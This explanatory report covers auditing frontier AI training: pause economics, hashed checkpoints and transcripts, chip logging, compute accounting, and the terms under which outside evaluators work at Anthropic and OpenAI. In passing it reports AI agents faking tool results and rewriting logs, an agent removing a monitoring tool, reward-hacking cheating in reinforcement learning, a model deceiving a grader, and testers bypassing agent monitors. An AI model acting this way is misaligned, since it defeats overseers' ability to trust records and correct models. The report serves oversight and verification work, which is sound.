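The loss from a pause depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. If a run uses 200,000 chips, a 30-minute pause idles them for 100,000 chip-hours and an 11-day pause for 53 million. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the first pause would cost $200,000 and the second $106 million. The real loss could be smaller, because a developer can use the idle chips for other work, as OpenAI did when it ran smaller training jobs during its August hold. It could also be larger if a competitor releases first.

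A simple comparison shows how certain the monitor needs to be. Let C be the cost of a pause, H the cost of carrying on with a real problem and q the probability that the alarm is real. If a pause would avert the whole of H, it is worthwhile when

C < q · H, or q > C/H.

Suppose pausing to investigate takes one day, and continuing with a broken grader would mean repeating 20 days of training. The pause is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 5% chance of being real, so a monitor whose alarms were false nine times out of ten would still save the developer money. If the harm also falls on another company, the total harm is larger, but the developer bears only part of it and may require too high a probability before pausing.

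Making pauses less disruptive also lowers the threshold. If staff can stop only the affected jobs and clear a false alarm in an hour, C falls from a day to an hour, and pausing is worthwhile when the chance of a real problem is above about 0.2%. This requires a fast off switch, jobs that can resume from a recent checkpoint, and someone on duty to review the evidence.

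## Keeping records that a later auditor can trust

An auditor who receives checkpoints and logs months after a training run cannot tell by looking at them whether the developer has altered them. An on-site monitor can vouch only for what they saw. As a middle course, the developer can commit to its records during the run, in a form that lets an auditor test them later without taking the developer's word.

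The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody has a practical way of finding a different file with the same hash. If the developer saves a checkpoint on Monday and sends the auditor its hash that evening, the auditor learns nothing about the model, but the developer can no longer swap the checkpoint for another without the auditor noticing. The developer could still have hashed a file that never came from the run, and most of the research described here tries to solve that problem. Much of it concerns treaties between rival states, where neither side would accept the other's word. Auditing a company is easier, and an auditor can use the methods that already work.

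### Snapshots, transcripts and sampled chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a government could check that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run. (Chinchilla is a language model.) A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a fragment of the parameters. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly pauses its work, copies the fragment to storage and records a hash of it. If the moments were predictable, the developer could load a harmless model just beforehand.

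The developer keeps a training transcript for every run, with the settings and random seeds, the training data in the order it was used, and a series of checkpoints. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer has to provide the transcript of the run that the hashed fragment came from. A fragment consists of millions or billions of numbers, so an unrelated run is extremely unlikely to produce the same one.

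The inspector then has to find out whether the transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspector repeats short segments of it. For each segment, the inspector loads a checkpoint, trains on the data that the transcript lists next, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The idea comes from earlier work on proving who owns a model. Shavit's problem is harder, because a developer that broke the rules knows the true history of the run and may be willing to use more computing to fake a history than it used for the run itself.

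Finally, inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They compare each serial number with a register of who owns which chips, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, but most ways of doing so damage the chip visibly.

Inspectors can sample fewer chips when the forbidden run is large. Suppose the limit is 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations and the owner of 100,000 H100 chips trains a model with twice that. Snapshots from the first half don't show a violation, because the run was still legal. The second half would occupy about 4,030 chips for a year at full speed. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of chips will take at least one in any given month. A chip picked at random has a 0.0403 × 0.95 chance, or 3.8%, of holding the evidence, so inspecting 60 chips over the year gives a 90%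 chance of finding at least one that does. For a limit the size of GPT-3's training run, about 1/400 as large, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine about 24,300 of the 100,000 chips each year.

Nobody has built the whole system. The chip's software cannot yet distinguish training a model from simulating the climate, so Shavit's proposal would have to exempt some chips from logging. Many older chips also lack the security features the system needs. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated logging parameters on individual chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away. An auditor who wants something sooner can ask the developer to hash its ordinary checkpoints, but unlike logging on the chips, this doesn't protect against a run that the developer never mentions.

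### Proving which data the model saw

Researchers have tested the transcript more than any other part of the scheme. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for ways to confirm that a developer had trained a model on the data it declared.

They begin by taking away the developer's choice of random numbers. The developer computes the run's random seed from the training data itself:

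s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r ).

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the pieces of data, ∘ joins the hashes end to end, and r is a short number that the developer may change to run several experiments on the same data. The seed fixes both the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one document changes the whole order, so a developer that has trained on one dataset cannot feasibly find a more acceptable one that fits the same checkpoints. Because the auditor can recompute the starting parameters, the scheme should also make it harder to plant the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described, in which the trainer tampers with the random draws.

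The next test relies on memory. A model briefly gets better at predicting text it has just seen, and the effect then fades. Choi and colleagues measure it as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on text d,

where W is the checkpoint. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. An auditor can take 1% of the text from each segment and see whether the jumps come where the transcript puts them. They did in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and in published models with up to a billion parameters. The effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training. Checkpoints that the researchers had made up by averaging two real ones lacked the pattern, and the test could also detect that a developer had skipped some of the declared data.

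The memory test cannot detect undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know which texts to test. When the researchers secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of one training segment, the test found nothing wrong. But the parameters had moved suspiciously far during that segment, and when the researchers repeated it with only the declared data, the resulting parameters were measurably far from the reported checkpoint.

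The memory and seed tests add about 1.3% to the computation of the original run, and repeating segments adds more. Choi and colleagues call their methods an opening proposal and do not claim to have proved them secure. The methods can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so a model that passes could still have a backdoor.

### How many segments to repeat

If a developer has falsified 1% of the segments in a transcript and an auditor repeats n randomly chosen segments, the chance of missing every false one is about 0.99ⁿ. For n = 300 this is 0.049, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the transcript has 10,000 segments, the check takes 3% of the run's compute.

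For Olmo 3's main run, 3% is about 42,000 chip-hours, or 41 hours on the original cluster. Grok 4's training took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and 3% of that is 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That would take about 43 days on a cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of it, and few auditors have such a cluster.

The number of segments to repeat depends on the share that is false, not on the length of the run, so shorter segments reduce the compute needed for the check. If the developer divides the same run into 100,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes only 0.3% of the run's compute. But the developer then has to save ten times as many checkpoints, each of which can take up terabytes.

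Spot checks can expose a developer that invented a large part of its training history, but they are much weaker against a small falsification. If only ten of the 10,000 segments are false, repeating 300 gives about a 26% chance of finding at least one, so an auditor worried about a few poisoned documents needs other evidence.

The developer must not know which segments the auditor will choose until it has committed to all of them. *SciCheck* (2026) automates this. At the end of each pass through the data, the software combines the hashes of all the checkpoints into a single hash and publishes it. It then selects segments using a random number generated afterward, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The developer keeps the selected segments and may delete the rest, so it never has to store more than one pass's worth of checkpoints plus the segments already selected. This saves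 a lot of storage, but it also destroys material that an auditor might want later to investigate a new suspicion. A developer that uses this method should also keep some of the unselected checkpoints.

### Repeating a step never gives quite the same result

Two identical runs on the same kind of chip drift apart because of tiny differences in how the hardware rounds and adds numbers, so an auditor has to decide how large a mismatch to accept. Choi and colleagues measure the mismatch by dividing the distance between the repeated and reported endpoints by the average distance the two runs moved from the starting checkpoint. If both moved 100 units and ended 2 units apart, the error is 2%.

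Whether 2% is suspicious depends on how much honest repetitions vary, which the auditor should measure by repeating a few segments several times. The tolerance also has to allow for the number of checks. If an honest segment has a 1% chance of failing, an auditor who repeats 300 honest segments has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. Repeating each failed segment once more, and objecting only if it fails again, cuts that to about 3%, provided the failures are random. A looser tolerance also reduces false alarms, but it makes small changes to the parameters harder to detect.

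The auditor also needs hardware that can reproduce the run, and may be unable to get it if the developer uses its own chips. Choi and colleagues suggest asking the developer to rerun a suspicious segment while saving checkpoints more often, then to repeat this within one of the shorter intervals until the remaining piece is small enough for the auditor to check.

Reinforcement learning poses a deeper problem. The scheme for fixing the data order requires the developer to have the data before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of the data during training. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to it. This gap is serious because the cheating that OpenAI found in 2026 arose in reinforcement learning.

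Part of the method probably still works. The developer can hash each batch of rollouts and scores as it arrives, and the auditor can later repeat the update to confirm that those rollouts and scores would have changed the parameters as reported. The auditor still has to establish that the rollouts are genuine. In OpenAI's impossible spreadsheet task, repeating the update would have shown nothing unusual, so the auditor also needs a record of what each tool returned to the agent at the time.

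### What researchers have built since

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, moved most of the checking into the training run. They designed their system to make academic results easier to trust, but it would suit an auditor too. At every update, the software records a compressed summary of the parameters before and after, along with hashes of the data. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one. It also picks about 1% of the updates at random and repeats them immediately. The developer does most of the computation, and anyone can later check the record with one ordinary processor.

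For a 2-billion-parameter model on two chips, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It almost always detected added, removed and substituted data in amounts large enough to poison a model, and it was much better than the earlier statistical tests at finding additions. The researchers had spread these changes evenly over the run. If undeclared data instead affected only ten updates, repeating each update with 1% probability would catch at least one of them about 10% of the time.

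Liu and Sharma tested a version in which a small program on the developer's own machine signs the entries, so trust in the record depends on that program. They disguise its code and assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate it. That assumption may be good enough for a leaderboard of academic models. But a company with billions of dollars at stake could put far more effort into breaking the program, so an auditor would want it to run on hardware that the developer does not control. The test also used only two chips, while a large training run might use 200,000.

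Cryptography offers a way to avoid trusting such a program. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about a secret file without revealing the file. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of proof. One kind shows that a developer carried out every training step correctly on data it had committed to. The other shows some narrower property. Step-by-step proofs are more useful to an auditor but very slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, 1/200 the size of the largest model they tested.

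A narrower proof takes much less computation. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer can prove that a model whose parameters it keeps secret reaches a stated score on given texts. This would let outsiders confirm figures such as the perplexity values that OpenAI wants to use for capability thresholds. An auditor would learn how well the checkpoint performs, but not what else the developer trained it on. Even proving that a given model produced a given answer is still too expensive for frontier models. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that the extra cost is orders of magnitude more than a business could bear, and a training step takes more computation than producing an answer from the same text.

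### Accounting for all the chips

A perfect transcript of one run doesn't rule out a second run on the same chips. Compute accounting looks for one by comparing the declared work with all the arithmetic the chips did, which is

operations = chips × top speed × utilisation × seconds,

where utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. For 100,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, the total is

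100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶.

An auditor seldom knows the utilisation exactly. At 35% the total is 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 45% it is 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The difference of about 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough compute for a second run.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². About 78 runs of 10²⁴ operations would fit within the uncertainty. To notice one of them, an auditor would have to know the utilisation to within about 0.13 percentage points.

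Timing can narrow the range. Suppose the auditor establishes that one update takes 10 seconds on the developer's cluster, and the transcript lists 700,000 updates. Those updates would account for 81 of the 90 days, and the developer would have to explain the other nine with its records of crashes, restarts and tests. In nine days, this cluster could still perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The auditor has to measure the update time on the full cluster, because a few chips in a separate building would not have the same delays in passing data between them.

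Power meters could help to estimate the total, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists two unsolved problems. One is working out the best utilisation a given job could reach and how much power it would draw at that level. The other is detecting code or data designed to mislead the spot checks. For now, compute accounting can expose a developer that leaves half its chips out of its declaration, but it can't show that a developer did no undeclared training.

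### Checking without seeing the secrets

Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor may see the data, code and parameters, and will keep them safe. A developer may trust a firm under contract with this access, but a government would hardly trust a rival with it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states may be unable to agree on limits unless they can verify them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, describes the ideal as showing one side that the other is following the rules while both sides' most important secrets stay safe.

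Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that the developer and the inspector have both examined and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer first hands over only hashes. Later it loads the actual files into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes, reruns the chosen training segments and reports whether they passed. The inspector never sees the files. The cluster can also test the finished model or search the training data for forbidden material.

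Such clusters would also be useful for ordinary audits, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists them among the things that still need to be built. A cluster that reports only "pass" or "fail" can check a rule written in advance, such as a ban on certain data, but an auditor who wants to understand why a model began to cheat has to read the rollouts.

### Logs that a model can write to

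Most of these schemes treat the developer as the party that might falsify a record. The Hugging Face attack showed that a model may do so too.

A chain of hashes protects against changes made afterwards. The logging software computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Altering entry 500 changes every hash from there on. If the software sends the latest hash to the auditor every evening, an agent that rewrites Tuesday's log on Friday leaves a mismatch it cannot repair, because the auditor already has Tuesday's hash. With this arrangement, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could have checked all but the last day of the agents' message board for later changes.

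The hash chain would not have exposed the tool results that some agents faked, because those results were already false when they entered the transcript, and hashing detects only later changes. Tool results should therefore also be recorded where the agent has no influence. Each tool's server should keep its own log of what it returned, under credentials that no agent can obtain, so that software can compare the log with the transcript. METR's advice to treat monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure applies to these logs as well. If AI agents help maintain the logging code, a person should approve every change to it.

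An agent may also stop the recording, as one of OpenAI's did when it removed a monitoring tool from a user's code. Numbering the entries lets an auditor spot any that are missing from the middle of a log, but not from the end. The recorder should send a signal at fixed intervals, even when there is nothing to record, so that the auditor can tell if it has stopped.

### What still needs a person

Suppose a transcript shows that the learning rate fell at step 40,000 and that staff went back to an earlier checkpoint two days later. An auditor can confirm both facts by rerunning segments of the training, but can't tell from them whether staff were repairing a hardware fault or had seen the model deceive a grader and decided to tell nobody. The intervention log that Apollo Research proposes would help, and the developer can hash it every day like any other file, but it contains only what people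 chose to write down.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore relies partly on people. It describes six independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, and countries have used both before. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie. The technical methods could eventually give stronger evidence, but the researchers expect that a determined state could get around them until the technology improves considerably.

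The technical methods also need people on site. They have to count the chips, because every calculation of total computing starts from that number. In the example above, overlooking 1,000 of the 100,000 chips would hide about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit in the draft treaty. They also have to compare serial numbers, look for damage, and confirm that each meter is on the right cable and that the recorder is connected to every cluster. If one cluster has no recorder, any perishable evidence there is lost, however good the cryptography is elsewhere. Scher and colleagues think reliable verification probably requires ongoing physical access to the chips, so they would give inspectors that access at first and rely more on automatic mechanisms as these improve.

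Shavit expects that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so checking the 60 chips in the earlier example would take about three weeks. It is harder to be sure that a recorder stays connected, since somebody could unplug it the day after the inspector leaves. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.

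## What outside evaluators inside AI companies were allowed to see and what they found

Before the autumn of 2026, outsiders who worked inside an AI company usually came for a few days or weeks to do one job. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR published the results in March. METR and Redwood Research ran a similar test at OpenAI in the summer. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

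In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators stay inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's. Both had signed agreements by late November, but on very different terms. The most detailed findings so far come from an older project at Anthropic, which the company says is separate from that promise.

### From promise to contract

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading developers and named METR as a suitable one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. According to a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI wrote a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".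 Evaluators then published a letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, asking for, at minimum, control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

On 29 September, the heads of six technology companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the one-page accord contains no rules for carrying it out, so a company could satisfy that measure with almost any kind of outside review.

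Anthropic had by then named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator but had not settled what Faculty would see. Publication was harder to negotiate. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both developers were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies routinely ask this of their contractors, but readers often need an evaluator's confidential information to judge the risk.

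Both developers disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and chose what to publish. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by firms that were new to it. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

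On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms that distinguish between familiar and new evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic can redact parts of their reports, but they can challenge the redactions publicly. The top tier, which so far includes only METR, has similar publication rights and adds employee-level access. Anthropic was also in the early stages of working with Faculty and was talking to Hugging Face.

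The six METR researchers at Anthropic can use roughly the same internal systems as its risk assessment teams. According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who study alignment risks. The researchers cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which develops tools for studying models' internal activity,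 will help monitor and debug training runs.

### The terms side by side

The table includes METR's earlier assessment at Anthropic as well as the agreements that followed the September promises.

| Evaluator | People and time | Subject | Systems and data | Access to staff | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, acceleration assessment | About 2.5 full-time staff, 12 August to 29 October | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal records; no use of unreleased models | About 15 interviews, with the most sensitive topics excluded | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
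| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | Six people, announced 15 October | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, with three exclusions | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Covert subversion by models and whether it is detectable | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, intervention records and monitoring systems | Researchers whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
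| METR at OpenAI | A first phase on one run | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run | Limited | OpenAI's standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators say so |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
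| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to models and systems, without further definition | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Will publish lessons and findings along the way |

METR's embedded team at Anthropic has the broadest scope because it can publish on incidents and company practices as well as models. As thezvi points out, none of the four assignments at OpenAI includes checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. This is a serious omission because checking those commitments is the job that most needs someone on site.

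The OpenAI terms look better for checking a training run. Apollo Research will get the records of staff interventions, which it had previously argued outsiders needed to see. METR can sample checkpoints and rollouts from a frontier run, choose what to look for in it and change its experiments as results come in. In the acceleration assessment at Anthropic, METR had records about training but did not test the resulting models.

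Apollo Research accepted an unusual restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. Either OpenAI must formally attest to the information or Apollo Research must establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. For example, if a researcher says that staff saw a model deceive a grader and continued training, but nobody wrote this down, OpenAI can keep the account out of the report. The rule protects OpenAI against mistaken or malicious gossip, but it also gives the company the most control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

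A developer's formal rights over a review are a poor guide to how much it will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto all of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the METR reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. In the acceleration assessment, Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely but removed most of the best evidence for them. Anthropic probably removed less from the October review because the reviewers had read only the internal version of the risk report and so had little confidential information to reveal.

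A developer can also influence a report without using any formal right. METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They say that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

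### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of a frontier developer's research so far. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, says work on it began well before the September promise. In his full statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he describes the project as separate from the embedded evaluators but a good illustration of why they are useful.

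METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down soon. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, dangerous capabilities could appear with little warning. The answer also affects Anthropic's obligations, because its safety policy has a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

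METR saw data on most of the research process, including test scores for internal models, the history of improvements in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute and headcount. It also saw staff surveys, the amount of code teams produced, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done without supervision. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believes to be the company's best informed on the subject, met the METR team often and spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for it.

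Anthropic turned down a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR described its flow of information as relatively narrow. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

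### How much faster

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score for each model. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Three of the models behind this estimate were unreleased. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, in August to September, and in September to October. METR could date such models by when most Anthropic employees gained access to them. According to thezvi, adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9.

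Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. The result also depends on what METR assumes about the spread of difficulty among the test tasks. Under different assumptions, the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Across that range, a year's progress would equal anywhere from about 13 months to nearly three years at the old pace.

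When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase.

METR's overall judgement of "around twice" therefore draws on more than the index, including evidence the public cannot see. Most of the team accepted this estimate, though METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. All these figures apply to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Nobody knows how far the gains extend to research problems with no clear answer.

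### Why it is faster

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. An outsider could not have established this from published information, because developers seldom disclose how much compute each run used.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The simplest reading is that AI contributed 80% of the extra speed, so if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by 20% without AI. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain and thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Brinsa reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said that people now try many ideas they used to skip because each took a day or two to implement.

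Some staff claims sound much more dramatic. In informal polls, in which employees voted by adding emoji to a message, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, the average for Mythos 5 had been about half that. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the answers are right, they are compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Suppose that AI speeds up half of the work by a factor of 12 and leaves the other half, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged. The overall speed-up is then

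1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85.

Even if AI did its half of the work infinitely fast, the overall speedup would only reach 2x. Further acceleration therefore depends on how much of the remaining work AI can take over. METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it may soon be able to.

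METR saw no significant evidence that a lack of computing power, data or better algorithms would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators a fuller set of transcripts only for their last visit, after they pointed out gaps. Both cases suggest that an agreement should leave time for follow-up questions after the evaluators see the first batch of data.

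### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what was missing.

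McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He justified them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

McCandlish's argument is reasonable for details of training methods. But the redactions do more damage here than they would in an ordinary financial audit, where readers know what standards the auditor applied. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Another expert might reach a different estimate from the same evidence. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, had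 argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the study of whether humans could lose control of AI has no settled methods, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. METR concedes in the opening of its report, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the report does not make the evidence transparent in this sense.

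The embedded team at Anthropic should be able to publish more. Its terms let Anthropic require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress do not obviously fall into any of these. If Anthropic redacts similar evidence from the team's reports, METR can dispute the decision publicly, though METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

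Another option is to show the unredacted report to someone who has no reason to spread it. Thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. The developer and the evaluator could take a less confrontational approach by agreeing beforehand on an independent reader, who would see both versions and state publicly whether the redactions changed the overall impression the report gives.

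### The same subject in May and November

In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR thought the results provided little information about the overall risk because the sample size was a problem, as were the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

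METR conducted a document review that was not limited to public information. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR during other projects. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

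By November, METR could make its own assessment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR could also compare the public August report with the private version. According to the public version, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been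 more informative than "less than two", and concluded that, overall, the public report understated the acceleration.

With the extra access, METR could conclude much more. In May it could show that Anthropic's evidence was weak, but not whether the conclusion was right. In November it had scores for unreleased models, which strengthened the case for a lasting change in pace, and compute figures, which ruled out one explanation. It could also see from a private report how the public one had been worded.

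It is much less clear that METR needed to be there during the work. An auditor could have seen the test scores, compute figures, headcounts and private risk report in December. The regular meetings with Anthropic's researchers probably helped METR interpret the data and ask for more data, but an auditor can arrange meetings too. Interviews and polls depend more on timing, because people forget how quickly they worked six months ago.

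Having evaluators inside the company didn't give the public an early warning either. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date it was judging, and Anthropic had finished training two more models by then. METR may have told Anthropic's staff about its concerns sooner, but outsiders learned of them only when it published. An agreement meant to provide warning should let the evaluator publish a short notice as soon as it believes the developer has crossed a threshold.

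The May and November reviews cannot serve as a controlled test of presence, or even of access, for several reasons.

The second estimate would have been more precise even with no change in access, because it drew on a longer period. In February 2026 there were about four months of data after October 2025, and by October 2026 there were twelve. If new models arrive at a steady rate and their scores are equally noisy, the error in a fitted growth rate is inversely proportional to the length of the period raised to the power of 1.5. Tripling the period therefore makes the estimate 3^1.5 ≈ 5.2 times as precise.

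The models and the threshold also changed. AI may have been speeding up research less in February than in October, in which case METR and Anthropic could each have been right about the date it assessed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes to its safety policy since the previous report, so METR's two reviews judged Anthropic against different thresholds.

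METR also spent about 28 person-weeks on the second study, with two and a half people working for 11 weeks. Data, staff time and contact with Anthropic all increased at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

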